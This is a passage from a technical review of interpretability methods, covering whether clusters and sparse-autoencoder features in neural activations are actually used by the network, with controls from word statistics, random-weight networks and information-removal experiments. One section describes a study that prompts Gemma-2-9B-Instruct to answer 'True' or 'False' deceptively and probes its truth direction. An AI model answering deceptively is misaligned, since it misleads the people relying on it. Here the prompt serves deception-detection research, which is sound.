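Researchers who study the internals of AI models have objected more generally that methods that break up one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. They were mainly objecting to *sparse autoencoders*, trained tools that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. But the objection applies equally to cluster analysis, and four simple cases show how the mismatch can arise.

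Sometimes the structure in a network's activations comes from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 2y. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as independent. Its activations will still trace the curve, perhaps in a distorted form, and an analyst may think the network has learned it. Clusters can arise this way too. If the numbers are the heights and weights of cats and horses, the activations will form two groups whatever formula the network applies. Real data contain many more regularities than a finite network can learn to use, and some of the unused ones will still show up in its activations.

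In other cases the network uses the structure but divides it differently from the clustering algorithm. Suppose activations lie evenly along a line from 0 to 100. K-means with ten clusters would typically cut the line into segments about 10 long. Later layers might treat everything below 48 alike and everything above 52 alike, but make fine distinctions in between. Most of the analyst's boundaries would then correspond to nothing in the computation, while the segments around 50 would group activations that the network distinguishes. A sparse autoencoder can make the same mistake on a curve. It might approximate the curve with 500 directions when the network uses a different set of 100, and a close fit to the activations would not reveal the mismatch.

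The third case concerns combinations. Imagine a network that represents four kinds of object, with colour in one coordinate and shape in the other:

| Object | Activation |
|---|---|
| Blue square | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (10, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 10) |
| Red circle | (10, 10) |

Later layers read colour and shape separately. Cluster analysis with k = 4 returns four clusters, one for each kind of object. A sparse autoencoder with four directions also tends to learn the four combinations, because it can then represent each object with one direction instead of two. With k = 2, grouping by colour and grouping by shape give the same total squared distance, 100, so the k-means objective doesn't favour either grouping, and k-means can't return both.

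The difference matters for combinations missing from the training data. A network that reads colour and shape separately could still handle a red circle correctly without having been trained on one, while a network with a separate response for each familiar cluster might not. Reading colour and shape separately also leaves later layers with less to distinguish, since ten colours and ten shapes make 100 clusters but only 20 values.

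Finally, a network can produce structure as a by-product of its own arithmetic. Suppose that a layer approximates x² for x between 0 and 3 with three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero when the quantity in its brackets is negative:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

The output is $a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3$. For x = 3 the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is also exactly right at x = 0, 1 and 2, and close between whole numbers. Activations with the same weighted sum give the same output, so (5, 1, 1) also gives 9, although it is some distance from (3, 2, 1) and no value of x produces it.

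An analyst who saw only the activations for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 would find that they vary most along a direction proportional to about (1, 0.74, 0.33). The first unit has the largest weight in that direction but the smallest in the output. In a network this small, the analyst can resolve the problem by checking the output weights. In a large network, thousands of calculations may share the same units, so the directions that one calculation uses can overlap with the by-products of others. Inputs that involve the same calculation may still group together and look meaningful, even along directions that no later layer uses.

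A defender of clusters can reply that more than one level of description may be legitimate. "Four kinds of object" and "two variables" both describe the table above accurately, and Shea already allowed for clusters nested within larger clusters. This seems right for descriptions of the activations. But as descriptions of the computation, the two make different predictions about what happens when someone changes only the colour coordinate or presents an unfamiliar combination. If both predict the results equally well, there may be no further fact about which one the network uses.

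Another reply is that activations provide information that weights can't. Someone might know every weight in a classifier that distinguishes A from B and still have no idea what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless with one set of inputs and dangerous with another. So studying activations seems necessary for saying what a network's states are about, even if other evidence is needed to find out how the network divides them up.

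The four cases also don't show how often the mismatch occurs, only that it is possible. Training may make it less common in some places than in others. Shea's argument is most plausible for the last hidden layer of a classifier, because training pushes the outputs into separate groups and that layer has to make the separation possible. It is less plausible for the middle layers of a language model, where one activation contributes to many possible next words and to the processing of later positions.

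### Use as a criterion

Philosophers who write about language models have since made the role of later computation an explicit requirement. The second of Harding's three criteria, *Use*, ties that role to a task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The cat and dog network fails this criterion because, although the first coordinate carries the right information, the network does its task without using it.

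Harding includes the criterion because claims about representation are supposed to explain why a system succeeds. She offers her criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation, not as a strict definition. To test for use, she proposes an intervention that removes the information and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. The intervention must also account for how the downstream system decodes the information. Otherwise, it might remove the information in a form that a probe can decode but leave it in the form that the network uses.

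*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a similar requirement for claims that a model has beliefs, but notes that it can be hard to say what using a belief should look like, because the high-level procedure by which a model turns beliefs into answers is still unclear. Clusters present the same difficulty, since a researcher needs some account of the task to predict how one cluster will behave differently from another.

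*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making the criteria depend on the task, because claims about representation then lose generality. What counts as a representation when a model judges grammar, for example, might not count as one when it translates. That is a real drawback for a general theory of representation. But whether clusters are units is a narrower question, and the answer seems bound to depend partly on the output, since a single layer can feed one later component that resembles reader A and another that resembles reader C.

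Shea has also put more weight on processing in his later work. He describes representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to carry out some task. A cluster that correlates perfectly with a property has the right kind of relation to the world, but to count as a representation it must also take part in the processing. Reader B would meet both this standard and Harding's.

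## Comparisons with language statistics and untrained networks

Researchers can test directly whether a network's later layers use a cluster by experimenting on those layers. They can first do an easier check by looking for the same pattern where the supposed computation can't be taking place, such as in a table of word counts or a network with random weights. If the pattern appears there too, finding it in the trained network is no evidence for the computation.

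The reason is a general one about evidence. Let U be the claim that a network uses its clusters, and let F be the finding that the clusters exist. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(\text{not } U \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose we find clusters in 95% of networks that use them. If we find them in only 5% of networks that don't, then finding clusters in a network multiplies the odds that it uses them by 19. If we find them in 95% of those networks too, the odds don't change. We use a control to estimate $P(F \mid \text{not } U)$, the probability of finding clusters in a network that doesn't use them.

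Chater and Conkey in effect ran such a control in 1992 and obtained much the same tree of words without the network. More recent work has explained why text alone can produce patterns like these.

### A circle of months from word counts

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle in activation space, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that word counts produce the same circle, so the circle alone doesn't show that models have learned to handle dates by moving around it.

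They took about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair of the 25,000 most common words appeared within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. For each pair, they then computed

$$M = \frac{2(r - 1)}{r + 1}$$

where r is the pair's observed frequency divided by the frequency it would have if the two words occurred independently. M is 0 for independent words and positive for words that occur together more often than that. A *word embedding* gives each word a fixed vector based on these co-occurrences. Standard training methods end up, approximately, with vectors whose dot products reproduce the table M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. Nothing in this procedure answers questions about dates.

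For months, M depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December. A cycle of four seasons is enough to show how this leads to a circle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
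| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

To find the vectors, one looks for the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of four numbers that the table only rescales. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, -1, 0) gives (1, 0, -1, 0) again, so the scaling factor is 1. The factor for (0, 1, 0, -1) is also 1, and for (1, -1, 1, -1) it is 0.2. The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), shifts every season equally, so it drops out when one subtracts the average. Scaling each of the other three to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its factor gives one coordinate for each season:

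| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.71 | -0.22 |
| Autumn | -0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | -0.71 | -0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle. The third raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

The particular numbers hardly matter. If M is a for a season with itself, b for neighbours and c for opposites, the eigenvectors stay the same and only their factors change, to a - c for the circle and a - 2b + c for the saddle. The circle is therefore the larger pattern whenever neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. With 12 months, the coordinates come in pairs,

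$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right)$$

where m is the number of the month and k is how many times the pattern repeats in a year. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval grows, which gives the once-a-year pair, k = 1, the largest factor. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a circle, and the faster patterns appear as ripples in further dimensions.

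The same calculation can produce clusters. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" belong to one group of words and "bread" and "soup" to another, and that M is 0.6 within each group (including a word with itself) and 0.1 between groups. After centring, only the eigenvector (1, 1, -1, -1) has a factor above zero. Its factor is 1, so the calculation places "cat" and "dog" at 0.5 and "bread" and "soup" at -0.5. The words form two perfect clusters, even though there is no later computation that could use them.

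Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months formed the predicted circle, and historical years formed the predicted open curve. They compared the shapes visually and did not score the fit. Some of the structure in Gemma came from tokenization. The strongest direction among its activations for US states mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Years that ended in the same digits had similar activations because each digit is a separate token.

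They also tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. They set M to 0 in the table for every pair of months, although they describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot, because the word has other meanings.) The circle survives because many other words are seasonal, and the order of the months can be reconstructed from them. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A table containing only the months and ten seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

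This makes the word-statistics explanation more robust, since it doesn't depend on lists of months or any small set of sentences. But nobody retrained a language model on the altered statistics, so the test shows where the circle in word embeddings comes from and only suggests that the circle in Gemma has the same origin.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument to symmetries other than a cycle. One case was the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion mirrors the notes, which exchanges major and minor. If the co-occurrence of two chords depends only on relations that these operations preserve, the major chords should form one circle and the minor chords another, interleaved in the same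 plane.

They tested this on 371 chorales by Bach. Averaging the entries that are equivalent under the symmetry reduced the co-occurrence table from 300 independent numbers to 19, and those 19 accounted for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The chords followed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related.

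The pattern also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This test is weaker because Storan and colleagues derived the prediction from the network's own activations and chose a layer where the structure was strong.

Their other case was a sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found in language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere along with finer ripples, which correspond to the saddle for the seasons. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the activations matched true positions in the sky with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The ripples appeared in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

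The evidence from text is much weaker here. Word counts from four astronomy books gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues had picked those four from a set of 24 because co-occurrence in them correlated with closeness in the sky. That selection favours a match, although only about one book in 24 would pass their threshold by chance. In 17 million words of Wikipedia text, the correlation was close to zero. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would give a sphere as sharp as Mistral's, and a large model could well have trained on that much. The books show that ordinary descriptions of the sky can produce the sphere, but not that they did so in Mistral, since a large model could also have trained on star catalogues that list the coordinates.

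### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the text and the network's design but removes everything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted autoencoders to the residual stream of the trained networks and of four altered versions:

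- the network as it was before its first training step;
- a network in which random numbers replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that stand for each token at the input and output;
- the trained network with a fresh random vector for every token it received, so that no word had a consistent input.

The last version was meant to fail because it gives the autoencoder no regularities to find. To score the others, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, texts in which a direction was active and had it generate an explanation of what the texts had in common. They then tested whether the model could use the explanation to identify which tokens in other texts activated the direction.

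In the largest network, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for random inputs were close to chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar. The gap between scores was wider in the smallest networks, where the random versions scored relatively low.

A random network can preserve a good deal of structure because it treats every input in a consistent way. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $h = \sum_j z_j d_j$, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

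$$Wh = \sum_j z_j (W d_j)$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. The nonlinear steps complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that they may even make the structure sparser. Clusters can survive in a similar way. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers have no reason to scatter those occurrences among the activations for other words. In the version of Pythia from before training, one direction responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Both are easy to explain, and neither reflects anything the network has learned.

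The entropy of a direction's activation across tokens did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Let $p_t$ be the share of a direction's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. The entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, is 0 if the direction responds to a single token and 2 if it responds equally to four. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks and tended to stay low in random ones. Some directions in the trained networks responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations, as one would expect if they represented abstract categories.

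For cluster analysis, this suggests setting aside the clusters that consist of one word or its near variants before counting the meaningful ones.

Heap and colleagues cite exceptions to this result, including earlier work in which explanation scores were clearly higher for trained one-layer transformers than for random ones, and a study of chess in which autoencoders recovered much more from trained networks. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reported that other researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' findings but attributed part of them to the automatic scoring. That is compatible with the paper's conclusion, which is about what the scores can prove. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks.

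### Random directions in the analysis tool

Even when the network has been trained, the sparse autoencoder used to analyse it may supply some of the structure. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each direction is for a given input, and a decoder, which holds the directions themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

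On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version performed almost as well as the fully trained autoencoder. Its explanations scored 0.88, against 0.90, and in another design it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. The fully frozen versions explained only about 60%. But on a test of how well a single direction can identify a topic or a sentiment, frozen random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70. An autoencoder with more than 70,000 directions will have some that correlate with almost any concept.

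The most relevant comparison for claims about computation is an editing test. The researchers encoded a word such as "Paris", replaced some of its coefficients with those for "Tokyo", and ran the rest of the network. A good edit makes the network place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings, soft-frozen ones up to 0.78, and ones with frozen random directions 0.57 to 0.62. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder found the network's own units. The test learns which coefficients to replace, so it can build a useful edit from many directions that mean little individually.

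Soft-frozen directions are still partly learned, since a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, but a soft-frozen direction can reach 0.6 with almost any target that training pushes it towards. The near-ties with this version show that the usual scores don't require precise directions, but not that learning is unnecessary. The fully frozen versions' lower scores on reconstruction and editing suggest that learning does help.

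Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more frequent than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore fit activations well without finding most of the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. Chanin reached a related conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* after auditing the standard set of tests, and advised against any use of two of them.

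### Dead salmon and control tasks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. Some places passed by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. It averages the activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and checks whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlate with positive or negative sentiment. Several do at the usual 5% level, but not after a standard correction for multiple tests. Without that correction, an analyst who tests 200 unrelated directions should expect about ten to pass by chance.

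A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss as a statistical accident. A review that contains "terrible" produces a different average activation from one that contains "excellent", even in an untrained network. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from the activations, but this doesn't show that the network computed it.

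The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network's score stands out. If it beats the scores of all B random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies bring it below 5%. Randomising a single block of layers can also test whether that block matters, and analysing a partly trained copy can show when a pattern emerges.

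Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes, randomise the labels instead of the network. Each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so much of its success may come from recognising individual words.

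The two kinds of randomisation catch different errors. A simple sentiment probe may pass a control task because it cannot learn arbitrary labels, yet do nearly as well on a random network as on a trained one. In that case, the probe has found real information about sentiment, but that information came from the input words, and training added little.

According to *The Dead Salmons*, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, as grouping by colour and grouping by shape did for the four coloured objects. More data or a stricter significance test would not show which explanation is right, though a well-chosen intervention might. Interventions also need controls, since the paper cites studies in which methods based on swapping activations produced explanations even for random networks.

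### What a failed control leaves open

A network may still use a pattern that comes from the data. If a control reproduces the pattern, then the pattern is about as likely to appear whether or not the network uses it. By Bayes' rule, finding the pattern should then leave the odds that the network uses it roughly where they were, not lower them. For example, clusters of identical tokens appear in random networks, but a trained language model still depends on which tokens it has received.

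The month circle may be one such case. Karkada and colleagues traced it to word counts, but they also cite evidence that language models use such patterns to do arithmetic on cycles, such as working out which month comes five months after November. Training could create the circle because of word co-occurrence and then build a calculation on it, since a circle is convenient for adding intervals that wrap around. Tracing the circle to word counts therefore doesn't show whether later layers use it.

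Word counts alone also don't explain how Gemma represents "May". When given only the word, the model places it away from the other months, as word embeddings do, because "may" is usually a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, its activation moves into line with the circle over successive layers. The network therefore does some computation to put it there, but that alone doesn't show that any later computation depends on its position.

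Passing a control is also only limited evidence that a network computes with a pattern. If the pattern is absent from both the text statistics and the untrained network, training must have produced it, but training can also produce structure that no later layer uses. For example, trained networks have stable regions, within which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, and untrained networks lack them. Finding out whether those regions coincide with clusters takes further experiments.

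## Experiments that remove information

If a network depends on a property of its input, it should do worse when its activations no longer contain information about that property. Researchers test this by finding the directions from which a probe decodes the property, removing them from the activations while the network runs, and measuring the change in its output.

In the simplest case, the probe uses a single direction, a vector $w$ of length 1. The researcher subtracts each activation's component along it,

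$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

and lets the later layers run on $h'$. For $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the component is 7 and $h'$ is (0.8, -0.6). After this step, which researchers call *projecting out* the direction, every activation has a component of 0 along $w$, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

Accuracy may still fall for reasons unrelated to the property, because an activation carries many kinds of information and removing any directions destroys some of it. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the network used the property.

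### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a general test of what information a language model uses. A single probe rarely finds every direction that carries a property, so they trained a linear probe, projected out its directions, and repeated these steps on what was left until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

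They applied the procedure to BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still identified the right word. Before they removed anything, BERT did so about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in its input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
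| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. This is good evidence that BERT's output depends on part-of-speech information. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy, possibly because BERT uses them only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property lowered BERT's accuracy.

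The damage was also what one would expect from losing grammatical information. When the test hid the word from BERT, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where the sentence needed a grammatical word, for example "rotate" in place of "and".

### Removal and the three readers

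In the earlier toy example, the first coordinates of the four activations have a mean of 5. Setting the first coordinate to 5 for every activation removes all the information it carries. Reader A, which checks whether the coordinate exceeds 5, then outputs 0 for all four, which is incorrect for the two high ones. Reader B, which doubles the coordinate, outputs 10 for all four, which is incorrect every time. Reader C ignores the coordinate, so its outputs don't change.

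Removal therefore shows that A and B depend on the first coordinate and that C does not. Like Shea's proposed test, it can't distinguish A from B, because it destroys both cluster membership and exact position. The size of the loss doesn't distinguish them either, since it depends on how the researcher scores the output. Similarly, the BERT results show that BERT depends on information about parts of speech, but not that it treats all nouns alike.

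The value that replaces the coordinate also matters. Projecting without first subtracting the mean would set the coordinate to 0, which lies in the low cluster. This would move the two high activations into the low cluster rather than remove information.

### Depth and attention in bracket models

The bracket-sequence transformers of Sharma and colleagues are a useful test case because the rules of the task are fully known. The *Dyck language* is the set of strings in which every bracket closes in the right order. The main version has 20 types of bracket and allows at most 10 to be open at once. The two-layer models learned to predict the next bracket and were 98% to 100% accurate on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their openers.

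Three quantities describe the structure of a string:

- *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open. In ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.
- *Distance* is the number of steps between two brackets in a tree that describes the nesting.
- The *stack top* is the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines the type of the next closing bracket.

Depth, distance and the stack top were all decodable to some extent. A probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The stack top was visible in the attention weights. In the second layer, a closing position gave at least 98% of its attention to the matching opener, compared with about 1% if it had attended equally to every position.

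Masking that one link eliminated almost all of the models' long-distance accuracy, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the models use the top of the stack, and that depth and distance can be decoded but are not used.

The conclusion about the stack top is well supported. The researchers also changed the type of an opening bracket and then, at the closing position, restored the activations from the original string one step at a time. Restoring them at steps before the second layer's attention almost never recovered the right answer, so the bracket's type must reach the closing position through this attention step.

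The conclusion about depth is weaker, partly because long-distance accuracy measures whether the model closes the right type of bracket, and the right type doesn't depend on depth. A model could use depth to predict when a string may end, and this score would largely miss it.

It also matters where the information is removed. The depth and distance probes used activations from after the final layer, when attention has already found the opener, so removing depth there can't show whether the model used it earlier to direct attention. The model may have done so. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe-aligned directions from the query and key vectors, which set the attention weights, attention to the correct opener collapsed. They suggest that the attention mechanism uses the decoded geometry. But they don't report the effect of removing random directions in this test, so some of the collapse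 could be damage that removing any directions would cause.

General damage was certainly large in the residual stream, which has only 64 dimensions:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones that encoded distance. This is consistent with the output not depending on distance. However, the activations may vary little along the distance directions, in which case removing them would have little effect even if the model used distance. None of these tests shows whether the bracket models use clusters. Other researchers have studied that question by replacing such models' activations with clustered substitutes.

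### Copies that survive removal

Sharma and colleagues also removed the stack-top direction that a probe had found in the residual stream. The probe was perfectly accurate, but removing the direction did far less harm than masking the attention link. They took this as further evidence that the model uses the stack top in its attention and not in its residual stream. But the output layer receives only the final residual stream, so that stream must contain the type of bracket to close, and the output must depend on it. If they removed the direction after the final layer, the small effect shows only that enough of this information survived outside that direction.

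*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this problem is common and gives a two-coordinate example. Suppose a network writes the same value $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ from the second coordinate. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, the network's output won't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need $y$.

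Researchers can check a removal by training a new probe afterward, which should fail if the property is gone. In small networks of five designs, Jiang found that removing a single probe direction almost never made the property harder to decode. Two of the tasks were to track whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, and how a series of moves has rearranged three objects. On these tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, until a new probe fell to chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and design, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by at most 4%.

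In one run, a new probe did no better than chance after the removal of 23 directions, yet the network still solved the task. This is a more convincing example of information that a network doesn't need, although the information might survive in a form that later layers can use but no linear probe can decode.

Jiang's experiments also included bracket strings, but they don't contradict the findings about depth. Jiang trained networks to output the depth itself, so they had to use it, whereas Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict brackets. If removing information has almost no effect in either kind of network, researchers need to check that the removal worked.

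*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, reports that the information at one layer remained almost fully decodable after an attempt to remove it, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The study therefore draws no conclusion about whether the network uses that information. Replacing the whole activation did change the answers, so something in it mattered.

Later layers can also rebuild information that an earlier layer has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which analyses the personas of AI assistants, avoids removal partly because a model can take the same information from several tokens, so deleting it at one position may have little effect.

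Attention links can have substitutes as well. Sharma and colleagues trained four models to match a verb to its subject. Masking the second layer's link to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. The fourth also passed the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked both links.

### Parts of a truth direction

A probe's direction can combine information the network uses with information it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such a mixture in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

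They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, each with its own direction, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction aligned with the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer changed:

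| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 13% |
| 54 features high in both rankings | 27% |
| Features high only in the probe ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not due to a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared features did, but it changed fewer of the model's answers.

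Some of the shared features' advantage comes from how Tiwari and colleagues chose them, since they had to rank high for their effect on the output. That can't explain all of it, because the 16 features that ranked highest on that measure alone changed only 5.4% of answers. The advantage was smaller on statements that weren't used in the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

The study's title is stronger than its result. Removing the probe's whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model depends on something in that direction. The probe also helped Tiwari and colleagues identify useful features when they considered how active each feature was as well as its direction. Removing 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers. The study therefore shows that alignment with a probe is a poor guide to which features matter, but it doesn't show that models generally don't use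 decodable information.

It also doesn't show whether the model treats truth as two categories. The count includes only answers that switch between "True" and "False", and a model that responded gradually to the truth direction would produce such switches too.

### Damage beyond the target

The opposite error is to blame the loss of a property for harm that came from removing other information. The largest removals in amnesic probing risk this error, since removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues tested for it by giving the correct labels back to BERT as extra numbers and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information as well. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more precise way to remove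 a property, also warned that the effects of removing hundreds of dimensions are hard to attribute to that property.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. With the original procedure, removing random directions did more harm than removing the target directions for two of the three properties, including grammatical relations. They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the direction from the centroid of all other classes to the centroid of the given class. LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about the property.

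For grammatical relations, each of these methods removed 41 directions. Word accuracy fell from 94% to 79% with mean projection and to 87% with LEACE, but stayed at about 94% with random removals. These results still support the claim that BERT depends on grammatical relations, but most of the original 87-point loss probably came from damage to other information. Mean projection caused about twice the loss that LEACE did, even though the two left the property equally hard to decode, so the size of a loss is a poor measure of how important a property is.

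Removing an equal number of random directions may also be too lenient a control, because activations often vary much more along a probe's direction than along a random one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control, in which the random directions removed as much of the activations' magnitude as the direction being tested. The tested direction was the one between the average text representation and the average image representation in models trained on both text and images. Removing it from Chameleon-7B reduced accuracy on navigation problems written in words by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing the random directions did not produce this selective loss.

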